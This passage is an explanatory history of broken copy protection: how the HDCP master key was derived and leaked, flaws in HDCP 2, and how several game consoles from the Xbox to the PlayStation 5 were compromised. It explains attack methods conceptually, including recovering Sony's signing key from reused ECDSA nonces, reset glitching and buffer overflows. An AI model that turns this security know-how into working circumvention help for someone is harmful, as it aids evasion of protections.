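With the matrix, an attacker can decrypt the traffic between any two devices and impersonate either of them. He can also make keys that are on no revocation list, by choosing a new public vector from the roughly 138 billion that have 20 ones among their 40 bits. Revoking HDCP keys would therefore have been useless against him, whereas revoking AACS keys protected some new discs for a while. If the authority had signed each public vector, he could not have invented devices, but he could still have eavesdropped or copied a real device's identity.

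The designers seem to have chosen such a weak scheme because of cost. They told Crosby and colleagues that HDCP had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switching circuits of a chip. The researchers estimated that standard cryptography would have needed fewer than 30,000. HDCP closely resembles a scheme that Rolf Blom published in the 1980s, and Blom recognized immediately that users who pooled their keys could break it.

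A manufacturer could get the keys without opening any devices, by licensing 10,000 key pairs for $16,000. That is $1.60 each, so forty of them cost $64. As the 2001 paper points out, the authority was in effect selling every licensee a large part of its master secret.

### From the paper to the key

The industry had warning of the flaw and time to fix it, but didn't. Crosby and colleagues thank Intel and Digital Content Protection for commenting on their paper, which still calls HDCP a "proposed" system and discusses its use in televisions as a possibility. Five years later, in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), Felten found no sign that the paper had changed Hollywood's plans. One reader of his posts was annoyed that anybody had mentioned the flaw before 100 million sets had been sold, because the industry could still fix the design.

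Another reader suggested a legal explanation. US law forbids selling devices that circumvent encryption, even if the encryption is weak. If the studios mainly wanted grounds to sue the makers of unlicensed recorders, a broken HDCP would work almost as well as a sound one. This is a guess about motives, but it fits how the companies behaved after the leak.

On 13 September 2010, somebody posted the matrix on the text-sharing site Pastebin. Intel tested it, found that it could produce device keys that worked with genuine ones, and confirmed this on 16 September. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* quotes Intel spokesman Tom Waldrop saying the company was still investigating how someone had obtained or worked out the master key.

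The public did not learn how the HDCP master key had been recovered until fourteen years after it surfaced. In *The Master Key*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress in Germany, two hackers, segher and Wanda (2024), said they had calculated it. They had found seven to nine key pairs in firmware updates published by manufacturers, far too few for the calculation. They considered buying many Mac laptops but could not easily extract the keys from them. In 2010, while studying Nvidia graphics chips for an open-source driver, Wanda came across the small security processor that decrypted each card's HDCP key. Outside code could not read the processor's secrets but could use them in calculations, and the results revealed them. Nvidia had already fixed these flaws in its next design, so the method worked on only three products.

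A colleague known as Bushing then bought about 45 cards from an online shop and returned them. The price had risen in the meantime and the shop refunded the higher amount, so the group made a small profit. The equations leave some details of the matrix undetermined, and segher filled these with random numbers so that nobody could work out which devices the keys had come from. WikiLeaks declined to publish the result, so the group posted it on Pastebin.

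This is the hackers' own account, but the numbers are plausible. Going by the 2001 simulations, 45 public vectors from the cards would have been enough about 96 percent of the time if they were random, and the firmware keys would have improved the odds. We can't tell from their account whether anyone else had the matrix earlier. In 2001 Ferguson already knew a practical way to get it, and others may have used one without saying so.

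The master key took nine years to surface partly because fear of prosecution kept some capable people away. Crosby called his discovery "a 20-minute straightforward application of 40-year-old math" and said he didn't expect to analyze any more such schemes while the US law stood. Extracting device keys from the chips was also difficult, as the failed plan with the laptops shows.

But the key probably surfaced so late mainly because film copiers had little use for it. It would have given them uncompressed video, which for a two-hour high-definition film at 24 frames a second comes to about a terabyte, some twenty times what a Blu-ray disc holds. They would have had to store all of that or compress it again as it arrived, whereas SlySoft's customers could already copy the compressed film straight from the disc. There may also have been an easier way to remove HDCP. In the comments on Schneier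 on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010), one reader mentioned owning a $25 switch that stripped the encryption, though another doubted that cheap ones existed and could name only one product that did it. A manufacturer could build such a device without the master key by using an ordinary licensed receiver chip. The licensing authority could in principle revoke that chip's key, but once the master key surfaced in September 2010, the manufacturer could generate another.

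Nine years can therefore pass between the publication of a flaw and its use in practice, even when the calculation takes seconds and the equipment costs almost nothing. The delay is little evidence of HDCP's strength. Manufacturers kept selling devices with the flaw throughout, and by 2010 it was in televisions and players all over the world.

### Felten's verdict and Intel's reply

Felten wrote that week that HDCP was "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned." Anyone with the master key could decrypt the signal on the cable or build an unlicensed device that passed as a licensed one, so HDCP had failed at both of its purposes. Felten expected consumers to notice very little. He thought HDCP had always been less a security system than a way of shaping the electronics market, and that manufacturers would go on buying licenses.

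Intel disputed the practical importance of the leak. Waldrop said that anyone who wanted to use the key would have to "make a computer chip," which he called difficult and costly (Yam, *Intel Confirms That HDCP Master Key is Cracked*). He also told Dark Reading that Intel did not believe software could do the job, and that it would use its legal options against any unauthorized device (*Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*). Schneier's readers objected within the hour that an FPGA, a chip that its buyer can configure to act as almost any digital circuit, would work instead. One reader priced a suitable board at $300 to $500.

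The readers were right, and the hardware cost a little less than they expected. In November 2011, fourteen months after the leak, Lomb and Güneysu showed in *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware* (2011) that an FPGA board could decrypt HDCP. The work was Lomb's degree thesis. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011), the materials cost about €200, and the board passed the decrypted picture to an unprotected screen. Güneysu took up the problem because of Intel's statement about cost. The university added that pirates would have little interest in the method because they had simpler ones.

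The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang put the master key into a product that anyone could buy. His NeTV, described in bunniestudios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*, sits on the cable between player and screen and overlays text, such as tweets, on the picture. It reads the two public vectors, uses the master key to calculate the shared secret, and replaces some of the encrypted pixels with its own, encrypted the same way. The screen accepts the new pixels because HDCP does not check whether the picture has changed. Cheap video cables often corrupt a few pixels, so a strict check would reject ordinary pictures.

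Huang designed the device with the law in mind. It never decrypts the film, so he argued that it does not circumvent the copy protection, and it works only between two devices that already have valid keys. Intel's legal threat evidently influenced what he was willing to sell, but it did not stop him from selling a device.

Later cases had equally mixed results. In 2016 a shop called Ace Deal agreed to pay Intel and Warner Bros. $5.2 million over devices that removed HDCP. It stopped selling them and accepted a ban on selling similar ones, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016). On December 31, 2015, Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, a Chinese manufacturer that sells video converters under the name HDFury. TechRaptor reported that the parties settled, and that LegendSky withdrew some digital-to-analog converters but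 kept selling the 4K devices that had prompted the suit.

Felten was right about security, and Intel was wrong about custom silicon. The law did cost some sellers a great deal of money, but it never rid the market of their products. Both Felten and Intel expected the licensing system to survive, and Digital Content Protection still had more than 550 licensees in 2015.

### Version 2

By the time of the Bochum demonstration, Intel was already offering a replacement, HDCP 2, which uses standard cryptography. Each screen has its own RSA key pair. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The screen sends the player its public key in a certificate that the licensing authority has signed. The player checks the signature and the revocation list, picks a random 128-bit secret, and sends it to the screen encrypted with that key.

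This removes the flaw identified in 2001. An attacker who extracts forty private keys can impersonate forty screens but can't use those keys to compute a forty-first, and the authority can revoke them all. The authority still has one irreplaceable secret, its signing key, but no device contains any part of it.

Standard ingredients did not prevent mistakes in how the designers put them together. The cryptographer Matthew Green reviewed version 2.1 in August 2012, in Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012), and described two flaws. The more serious one concerned a shortcut for devices that had connected before. Some screens have nowhere safe to store the shared secret K, so they hide it with a mask P and give the masked version to the player to keep. The masking operation, written ⊕, undoes itself when repeated:

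(K ⊕ P) ⊕ P = K.

The player's choices determined the mask, and the screen never checked whether the player was genuine. An impostor could therefore make the screen reuse the mask and reveal K, which was enough to decrypt a recorded session. Martin Kaiser confirmed the flaw on a Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone.

The other flaw Green described, which Alon Ziv had found earlier, was in the test of whether the screen is near the player. The screen has to answer within 7 milliseconds, to stop people from relaying video over the internet. The test had two versions, and an attacker in the middle could make the player run one while the screen ran the other, which gave him as much time as he needed. Cryptography Engineering draws the lesson that the more options a protocol offers, the more easily its two ends can disagree about the state of the exchange.

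Green had first published the post about three weeks earlier, but took it down to give the manufacturers time to fix the flaws. Digital Content Protection responded with version 2.2, which appeared to correct both flaws, at least in new devices. It had learned of a much worse flaw in 2001 and left it in place.

Version 2.2 became the standard protection for 4K video, but it had to coexist with version 1, and better cryptography could not fix that weakness. In early November 2015 LegendSky shipped its first 4K converters, and a few days later pirated 4K copies from Netflix and Amazon appeared online. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection “Stripper”* gives this sequence but notes that nobody had established how the pirates made the copies. The lawsuit accused LegendSky of removing the encryption. LegendSky replied that its devices only converted version 2.2 to older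 versions such as 1.4, that the HDCP license permitted this, and that Netflix and Disney were among its customers (TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims*). The settlement left the dispute unresolved. If LegendSky was right, its converters did not break version 2.2 but passed 4K films to a version whose master key had been public for five years.

Version 2.3 followed in 2018. It requires a hardware root of trust and checks on the device's software while it runs, according to *Why Large, High-Res Displays Need HDCP 2.3* by the chip-design company Synopsys. In June 2026, Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues considered in *Now Playing in Plaintext* whether streaming services could protect their audio by sending it only through HDCP outputs. One of their objections was that HDCP is "subject to known vulnerabilities," though they did not specify which version.

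## How long did game consoles hold out, and what brought them down?

Attackers got past some of the protection on five of these six consoles within about a year of launch, and on the sixth, the PlayStation 3, after more than three years. Yet a console should be easier to protect than a film disc or a video cable, because a single company designs it, approves its games and can usually update its software, while AACS and HDCP had to work on products from many manufacturers.

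| Console | On sale from | Main weakness | First break | Usable break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | Secret key crossed the circuit board unencrypted | About 4 months | Add-on chips, within about a year |
| Wii | November 2006 | Faulty games and bootloader | 1 month | Copied discs in 2007, owners' own software in 2008 |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Disc drive, hypervisor bug, later reset glitching | Within a year | Copied discs in 2006, owners' own software around the end of 2009 |
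| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | Kernel bug, then a repeated number in Sony's signatures | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | Bug in the boot ROM | About a year | About a year |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | Software bugs | About a year (partial) | 5 years 10 months on recent software |

### The original Xbox

Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on every Xbox and had to earn the money back from games. *Keeping Secrets In Hardware* (2002), a talk by Andrew Huang, who later built the NeTV, estimated that a buyer had to purchase about 20 games before the company broke even. Microsoft never recovered the loss from owners who used the console as a cheap Linux computer or only played copied games.

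The Xbox was essentially a PC with secure boot added. A hidden 512-byte program decrypted the bootloader, the bootloader decrypted and checked the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel checked the signature on each game. Microsoft put the hidden program inside a support chip, which Huang considered very hard to probe. But the processor was a separate chip, so the program had to cross the circuit board every time the console started, and it crossed unencrypted with the bootloader's key inside it.

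*SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, attributes this to cost. A custom processor with room for the program would have been more expensive, and Microsoft assumed that the connection was too fast for amateurs to read. Huang read it with a small adapter board and a programmable chip left over from his thesis. He estimated that a purpose-built version would cost $50 to $100. Every Xbox used the same key, so he had to extract it only once.

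The key let attackers read the bootloader, but the console was still supposed to detect changes to it. Microsoft had planned to use a cipher in which a change to any byte garbles everything after it, so the hidden program could save space by checking only the last four bytes. Late in the design, Microsoft switched to RC4, in which a changed byte affects only itself. An owner could then rewrite almost the whole bootloader and still pass the check. The mistake was easy to make, and Huang wrongly wrote in his own slides that RC4 garbles everything after a changed byte.

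Microsoft responded with a revised chip that had a new key and a real integrity check. Attackers read the new key the same way as the old one. The new check used an algorithm that gives the same result for certain pairs of different inputs, so attackers could alter the bootloader and still pass the check.

Some hackers avoided handling Microsoft's key for fear of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and found attacks that did not need it. One attack exploited the way the hidden program was meant to stop the console after a failed check. The program ran past the last address in memory, where Microsoft expected the processor to halt, but the processor continued from address zero, where the attackers had put their own instructions.

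The Xbox held out for four months, according to the table in *Playstation 3 Hacking*. Modchips, small circuits that an owner adds to the board to defeat the console's checks, soon made the break usable. The first ones needed a lot of soldering, but later ones needed much less or none because Microsoft had left a factory programming port active to save money. Eventually owners didn't need a chip, because several games failed to check the length of saved games before loading them. Xbox games ran with the same privileges as the kernel, so a specially made save file gave full control of the console, as sergioprado.blog's *Breaking the console* explains.

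### The Wii

Nintendo's Wii went on sale in November 2006 with an encrypted start-up sequence, and it accepted only software that Nintendo had signed. Michael Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* includes a table that lists the Wii as having held out for one month. Chips fitted to the disc drive soon let owners play copied games, and in December 2007 the hacker Bushing explained at the Chaos Computer Club's congress how his group had got into the system itself.

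From early 2008, owners could run their own software without opening the console by exploiting a bug in one of Nintendo's own games, *The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess*. The game set aside a fixed space for the name of the hero's horse and never checked that the name fitted. A saved game with an overlong name could overwrite the memory next to it and make the console run the owner's code. Nintendo's signature on the game was valid, but it only proved that Nintendo had approved the program and didn't rule out bugs.

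By the end of 2010, the Wii had been open to unofficial software for three years despite nine firmware updates, according to *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), the slides of a talk by the group fail0verflow. About 30 million of the 73 million consoles had a vulnerable bootloader. The Homebrew Channel, a menu for starting unofficial programs, had a million users, or about 1.4 percent of consoles. That figure leaves out people who only used drive chips to play copied games, but it suggests that most owners ignore even an easy hack if all it offers is hobbyists' software.

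Bushing and segher, two of the speakers, had recovered the HDCP master key earlier that year. Their slides mention an unnamed "full reconstruction" that had made the news, but the details are blacked out. The reference is probably to HDCP, and it lends some support to the account segher and Wanda gave fourteen years later.

### The Xbox 360

Microsoft corrected most of the first Xbox's mistakes in the Xbox 360, which it launched in November 2005. The first boot program was inside a custom processor, so nobody could read it from the board. Tiny fuses in the processor held a key unique to each console. They also recorded updates, to stop owners from going back to older software. A hypervisor, a small layer of software beneath the operating system, controlled access to memory and let code run only after checking its signature. The processor encrypted the hypervisor's memory.

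The disc drive was much less protected. The processor could check the signature on a game's data, but it relied on the drive to check that the disc was an original. Microsoft bought its drives from several suppliers. One early model kept its secret key unencrypted in a separate memory chip and accepted altered firmware. Another protected its firmware but had a factory mode that let anyone overwrite it. In 2006 owners could play copied games by reprogramming the drive, but they still couldn't run their own programs.

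Harrison and colleagues describe a long series of failed fixes. One new drive revealed its key if the owner cut the power with the tray half open. The next drive no longer sent the key over the same connection, but sent it over a different one. Microsoft later used a tiny wire inside the chip package to disable firmware rewriting, and hackers sold kits that helped beginners drill through the package at the right place to cut the wire. The underlying fault in most of these drives was that they ran new firmware without checking a signature.

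Hackers defeated the hypervisor about a year after launch by exploiting a small programming error. The hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits of a 64-bit number but then used all 64. An attacker could put a harmless value in the lower half and use the upper half to direct the hypervisor to unencrypted memory that he controlled. The first version of the attack worked through the game *King Kong*. To avoid loading the game every time, hackers found a way to deliver the same attack at start-up through a debugging port and an auxiliary chip with unsigned firmware. Many owners used this version from around the end of 2009.

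Microsoft fixed the bug with an update, and the fuses should have prevented anyone from restoring the old software. But the console compared a check value with the correct, secret one byte by byte and stopped at the first difference. Each correct byte delayed the answer by about 2.2 milliseconds. As with the four-digit lock, this side channel let an attacker guess one byte at a time. A 16-byte value then takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts instead of up to 2^128. A cheap controller attached to the board could find the value within a day.

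In 2011 two hackers called GliGli and Tiros found an attack that needed no software bug. Their chip slowed the processor, then sent it a reset signal too short to restart it, just as the processor was comparing the next program's hash with the expected one. The comparison wrongly gave zero, meaning "no difference", so the console started the altered program.

Microsoft added random delays and repeated the check, which stopped the glitch, but weaknesses elsewhere let owners return to the older bootloader. Microsoft then removed the wires on the board that attackers used for timing, but the same signals were still available at the edge of the processor, and somebody sold a plastic clip with spring-loaded pins to reach them. Only the final version of the motherboard ended the attack. Harrison and colleagues say that version is widely considered secure against physical attacks, but it did not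 protect the consoles Microsoft had already sold.

### Three breaks in the PlayStation 3

The PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006 with a hypervisor, signed software and, unusually, a processor core that could run in isolation, so that the rest of the processor could not read the core's memory. Sony used this core to decrypt software and handle keys.

George Hotz, an American hacker known for his work on the iPhone, first broke the PlayStation 3's protection in January 2010. He ran Linux on the console, which Sony then allowed on older models, and disturbed the memory with electrical pulses while the hypervisor was changing the record of which memory Linux could use. Linux kept access to memory that the hypervisor should have taken back. This gave Hotz control of the hypervisor but did not let anyone play copied games.

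A usable break followed in August 2010, when a company announced PSJailbreak, a USB stick that exploited a bug in the kernel's handling of USB devices. The hypervisor and the isolated core stayed intact, but pirates didn't need to break them. As fail0verflow pointed out in its slides, the hypervisor never checked whether the kernel and the games were genuine, so anyone who controlled the kernel could run copied games from the hard disk.

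Sony blocked the stick with firmware 3.50. Hackers had meanwhile extracted the keys to the console's service mode, and could use them with a leaked Sony service program to return a console to older firmware.

The group fail0verflow then used the open kernel to attack the isolated core. The core would decrypt Sony's programs for whoever controlled the kernel, so the attackers could read the code without the keys. They found a bug in that code, in how the core loaded its revocation list, the list of programs that the console should refuse. The core relied on the length given in the list when copying it into protected memory, so an overlong list could overwrite the code there. The attackers used this to get the decryption keys.

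### How a repeated number revealed Sony's signing key

fail0verflow could use the decryption keys to read everything on the console, but the console would still run only software Sony had signed. Sony kept the private signing key at its own premises, not in any console. The group calculated it from the signatures.

Sony signed its software with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme based on elliptic curves. Points on such a curve can be added by a fixed rule, and mG means the sum of m copies of the point G. Calculating mG from m is easy, but finding m from mG is infeasible. G is public, and so is N, the number of terms after which the sequence G, 2G, 3G, ... repeats. All arithmetic below is modulo N, so only remainders after dividing by N count.

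Sony has a private key k and publishes the point Q = kG. To sign a program it calculates the program's hash e, a number that serves as a fingerprint of the program, and picks a secret random number m. The signature is the pair of numbers

R = the x-coordinate of mG,

S = (e + kR) / m.

Anyone can see e, R and S, so the second line is one equation with two unknowns, k and m. A second signature with a new random number adds another equation but also another unknown, so collecting signatures doesn't help.

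Sony used the same m every time. Since R depends only on m, all its signatures also had the same R. Two programs with hashes e₁ and e₂ then give two equations for the same two unknowns:

S₁ = (e₁ + kR) / m,

S₂ = (e₂ + kR) / m.

Subtracting the second from the first removes k:

S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂) / m, so m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂).

Putting m back into the first equation gives the private key:

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R = (e₁S₂ − e₂S₁) / (R(S₁ − S₂)).

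Suppose, for example, that k = 7, m = 3 and R = 5. A program with hash 10 gets S₁ = (10 + 35)/3 = 15, and one with hash 1 gets S₂ = (1 + 35)/3 = 12. An attacker sees only the hashes 10 and 1, the signature values 15 and 12, and R = 5. He calculates m = (10 − 1)/(15 − 12) = 3 and then k = (3 × 15 − 10)/5 = 7. The actual numbers have about fifty digits, but a computer can still do the calculation in a fraction of a second.

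ECDSA itself remained sound. The mistake was in the signing program that Sony ran on its own computers, so no extra protection inside the console would have prevented it.

### Why Sony could not take the key back

Somebody who knows k can pick any m and sign any program. To check a signature, the console calculates the point

(e/S)G + (R/S)Q

and compares its x-coordinate with R. Because Q = kG, this point is ((e + kR)/S)G, which is mG. A hacker's signature passes for exactly the same reason as Sony's, so the console has no way to tell them apart. Hotz soon published a Sony private key. Sony sued him and later settled.

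To undo the damage, Sony had to make existing consoles stop accepting the old key. The slides list which parts of the start-up sequence Sony could change. Sony could neither update nor revoke two of the earliest programs, bootldr and metldr, so they would always accept whatever they accepted in 2006. Sony could update the hypervisor and several of the loaders but could not revoke the old versions, so an owner could reinstall an old version with known flaws and the console would run it.

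Existing games were a further obstacle because every PlayStation 3 game since 2006 carried the old type of signature. A console that rejected those signatures would have rejected its owner's games. Sony could in theory have listed all genuine older programs and accepted the old signatures only for those. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* called this an enormous job and predicted that hackers would add their own programs to the list anyway. The DVD licensors had faced the same compatibility problem with their weak cipher in 1999.

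### Did Linux keep the PlayStation 3 safe?

Steil thinks the PlayStation 3 held out against hackers for so long because Sony let them run Linux, an explanation that has little to do with the console's security. He had argued in 2007 that any popular locked-down device eventually gets hacked, first by people who want to run Linux or homebrew (their own hobby programs), and that piracy follows as a side effect. Sony's OtherOS option let any owner install Linux from the start, and Sony sponsored the Linux version. Linux could not use all of the hardware, but Steil thought it was enough to remove most hackers' reason to attack.

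Sony then left OtherOS out of the slim model of September 2009, and in April 2010 firmware 3.21 deleted it from older consoles. Owners who refused the update lost access to online services. Hotz's break came four months after the slim model's release, the USB stick after eleven months, and the signing key after fifteen. According to GamesIndustry.biz, the members of fail0verflow said they were motivated by the removal of Linux. Their version of Steil's table changes the PlayStation 3's figure from "4 years" to "12 months", the same as the Xbox 360's, by counting from when Sony closed the system. Steil even said that if Sony had kept OtherOS, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first system that nobody hacked.

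Many of his readers thought this was naive. The most detailed objection came from a commenter called John, who said he had developed a console hack. He asked why anyone selling modchips for $150 would expect to make money from hobbyists when pirates were the obvious customers. He wrote that several of the supposed Linux hackers also belonged to groups that released pirated games. He said he had made his own hack for piracy and had added anti-piracy measures only as cover.

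Felix Domke, who had hacked the Xbox 360, replied that businesses rarely make the first break because they can't know in advance whether paying for research will produce one. Instead, hobbyists find a way in and companies then turn it into a product. John had cited Huang's work on the Xbox as a hack that needed expensive equipment, but Domke said the equipment cost under $200. If Domke is right, a maker that keeps hobbyists content also deprives pirates of the discoveries they rely on. The PlayStation 3 doesn't fit this view well, because its first usable break came from a company, and Steil conceded that piracy seemed to have been a key motive.

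Other readers objected that Hotz started before anybody knew Sony would remove Linux from existing consoles, and they doubted that a company could develop and manufacture a USB stick in the four months after April 2010. Steil answered that Hotz had begun after the slim model came out and had hoped to find flaws that would work on it too. This seems a fair answer for Hotz, but the dates for the USB stick fit either explanation, since nobody outside the company knows when it began work.

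OtherOS gave hackers less reason to attack the PlayStation 3, but it also helped them, because Hotz launched his attack from inside Linux. With only one console, we can't separate the two effects or say how long a PlayStation 3 without Linux would have lasted from 2006. Still, hackers' motives probably account for part of the four years. The design had flaws that fail0verflow found within months of taking a serious interest, so it's hard to believe that its strength alone had kept people out.

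### The Nintendo Switch

The Nintendo Switch, released in March 2017, used Nvidia's Tegra X1, which was not designed only for Nintendo. In 2018 Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed a flaw in the chip's boot ROM. Its recovery mode accepted data over USB without limiting the amount. By sending too much data, an owner could overwrite adjacent memory and run their own code before the console checked any signatures.

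The first break and a usable break came at almost the same time. The attack required physical access, a USB cable and a piece of wire. Nintendo could not update the boot ROM, so every Switch with the original chip is permanently vulnerable, and the company could fix the flaw only in later consoles with a revised chip. The bug was the same kind as the one exploited through the horse's name on the Wii, where Nintendo could release an update that blocked the faulty saved game.

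### The PlayStation 5

The PlayStation 5 went on sale in November 2020. Partial breaks began about a year later, when fail0verflow announced that it had obtained some of the console's keys and the security researcher Andy Nguyen showed its hidden debug menu. Neither released a tool at the time. Researchers later published Byepervisor, which defeated the hypervisor, but only on the earliest firmware. Most of the breaks that followed also worked only on consoles whose owners had not installed updates, and Sony generally requires the latest firmware for online play and often for new games.

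Boot ROM keys for the PlayStation 5, which no update could replace, may have leaked at the end of 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak*, the alleged keys appeared late on 31 December. TechSpot reported that one hacker had posted about them on X, which quickly removed the post, and that another hacker had backed up his claim. It also reported that the keys were circulating on a wiki for PlayStation 5 developers. TechSpot took the two hackers' names from a blog called The CyberSec Guru. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* relied on the same blog for the claim that Sony could not repair the damage, but added that this depended on the keys being valid.

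If they are, an attacker can decrypt the first bootloader and search it for bugs, and Sony can change the keys only in chips it hasn't made yet. This would still be a much smaller loss than the PlayStation 3's signing key, because decryption keys let people read a program but not sign a new one. The jailbreaks released in 2026 depended on software bugs, and Sony has been able to block them with updates.

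In April 2026 Nguyen got Linux and PC games running on a PlayStation 5, though only on old firmware. A jailbreak called Relapse followed on 29 September. It worked on nearly every firmware version before 14.00, which Sony had released about two weeks earlier, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026). It took less than a minute, and most new consoles in the shops still had vulnerable firmware. Owners were apparently already playing pirated copies of *Marvel's Wolverine*, which had come out on 15 September. Relapse came five years and ten months after the console's launch and is the first PlayStation 5 break that an ordinary owner with a fairly recent console could use.

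Sony responded by cutting off consoles that did not update. By mid-October its online network reportedly required firmware 14.10, although Sony had not confirmed this (SecurityDog, 2026, *Jailbreak-PS5 verliert offenbar den PSN-Zugang, was geht noch?*). Owners who kept the jailbreak lost online play and the PlayStation Store, and might be unable to start some games they had bought as downloads. The hacker Gezine then showed an exploit on 14.10 but did not release it (GamesRadar+, *Another PS5 jailbreak has seemingly arrived ahead of GTA 6*). Sony patched the console again within days, and Harper (2026) wrote in *Sony Patches PS5 Again* that hackers were breaking new firmware nearly as fast as Sony could release it.

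This resembles the contest over AACS keys, but Sony is in a stronger position than the film studios were. A studio could change only the discs it had not yet pressed, whereas Sony can change consoles already in people's homes, provided their owners want something from its network. An owner content to stay offline with the games he has can ignore every update. For example, a PlayStation 5 on firmware 13.20 could run Linux in October 2026, but Sneddon (2026) reports in *PS5 Linux hack now supports (some) newer firmware versions* that 14.x blocks the exploits this needs.

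Sony also pays people who report bugs, and during 2026 this began to divide the hackers. In early September a hacker called Jordy reported two memory bugs to HackerOne, which handles Sony's payments. HackerOne told him that others had already reported them and he would get nothing, so he promised to release them (Parreno, 2026, *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*). In October he accepted $50,000 for a hypervisor flaw he had found with the help of AI, and Linux enthusiasts complained that this ended their plans, according to CriticalPixel's *Sony Pays $50,000 for PS5 Hypervisor Bug, Homebrew Fumes* (2026). Nguyen had already given up his Linux project in September, blaming people using AI to find bugs, who had reported an exploit to Sony against his wishes (Rudra, 2026, *The Famed PS5 Linux Project Lead Quits Over a Premature Exploit Report*). AI tools have so far helped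 Sony close at least two holes in the console, but people who prefer to publish what they find or keep it secret can use the same tools.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The causes of these breaks matter for any later device, because they largely determine whether its maker can repair what it has already sold.

| Cause | Examples | Repair of consoles already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Design error | Xbox key sent unencrypted across the board; Xbox 360 drives that accepted unsigned firmware; PlayStation 3 hypervisor that did not check the kernel | Seldom possible without new hardware |
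| Software bug | Saved games on the Xbox and Wii; Xbox 360 hypervisor; PlayStation 3 USB handling; Switch boot ROM; PlayStation 5 jailbreaks | Usually possible, but never in a boot ROM |
| Physical fault | Hotz's memory pulses on the PlayStation 3; reset glitching on the Xbox 360 | Partly possible, if owners cannot return to older software |
| Leaked or recovered key | PlayStation 3 signing key; alleged PlayStation 5 boot ROM keys | Not possible if the boot ROM or another fixed stage depends on the key |

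Keys rarely leaked unless some other mistake exposed them. Huang could read the Xbox key because of a design error, and fail0verflow could calculate Sony's key because of a mistake in Sony's signing program. Nobody has explained publicly where the alleged PlayStation 5 keys came from. Most of the usable breaks combined several causes. Attackers on the Xbox 360, for instance, used a timing leak to bring back a software bug that Microsoft had already fixed.

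Harrison and colleagues sort the attacks on both Xboxes differently, by what the designers failed to do. In nearly all cases, the designers either failed to check stored code or data properly or let secrets leave a chip unencrypted. Harrison and colleagues conclude, more strongly, that mistakes in architecture and implementation made most modchips possible, and that a careful designer could have prevented them. The evidence on the Xbox 360 fits this quite well, because the last version of the console corrected the mistakes one by one and the attacks stopped.

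The 2024 review even counts reset glitching as an implementation mistake, on the grounds that a designer can repeat important checks at random intervals and filter the reset signal inside the chip. This is the most debatable part of its argument, because a program can be entirely correct and still fail if somebody makes the processor skip an instruction. A designer can make that harder without ever proving it impossible. At the time, the review could cite the Xbox One as a console with careful security and no known modchips, but Gaasedelen's glitch attack broke the original model in 2026.

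The review is more convincing about the equipment attackers needed. Features on a circuit board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those inside a chip, so an attacker can reach them with a soldering iron and ordinary test equipment, while altering a chip takes laboratory machines. Only one of the breaks described here required cutting into a chip's package. Owners of some Xbox 360s had to drill into a drive chip to cut a wire, which took a kit and a steady hand but no laboratory. Huang opened one of the Xbox's chips, but according to Domke he did it out of curiosity, and his attack didn't need it.

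## Why did the Xbox One last more than twelve years?

The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM until March 2026. Microsoft's engineering deserves much of the credit, but pirates and hobbyists probably also had less reason to attack it than they'd had with earlier consoles. It's hard to say how many of the twelve years this weaker motive accounts for. The answer matters for AI accelerators because their owners may want to remove the restrictions on their hardware much more than Xbox owners did.

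### A console that trusts one chip

Tony Chen began working on Xbox security in 2011 and helped design the Xbox One with the chip maker AMD, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*. In 2019 Chen explained that the designers didn't trust any data the console read from its flash memory, hard drive or even working memory. 3mdeb adds the disc drive. The designers assumed the owner had exposed every pin on the main chip and could attach a device that imitated a genuine part. They trusted only the inside of the chip, because its 28-nanometer circuits are too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable cost.

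On the first Xbox, the secret key crossed the circuit board unencrypted, and on the Xbox 360, the processor relied on the drive to recognize genuine discs. The Xbox One decrypts a game inside the main chip and encrypts it again with a different key before putting it in working memory, so somebody who taps the board sees only encrypted data.

A security processor inside the main chip controls booting and manages the keys. Each key is available only at the boot stage that needs it, then becomes inaccessible until the next boot. For example, only the boot ROM can use the global key that decrypts the first bootloader. An attacker who later takes over the operating system can't extract that key, because nothing running then has access to it. The security processor also prevents owners from going back to older software, an ability that had been a recurring weakness of the Xbox 360.

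Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than about ten games, or $600. At that price, an owner who would copy only five games would do better to buy them, but one who would copy thirty would still save about $1,200. Meeting the target could therefore limit piracy without ending it.

The $600 has to be the cost per console, since owners can share the cost of discovering an attack. Either the attack must remain expensive to apply to each console, or Microsoft must be able to block it soon after somebody finds it.

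For most of the console's software, Microsoft relied on updates to stop attacks after they occurred. According to the abstract of Markus Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the firmware, hypervisor, kernel and programs each have their own protection, and their keys change between versions. Breaking one version therefore doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run the next. The boot ROM was the only critical code that Microsoft could not replace.

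### Two faults in one start-up

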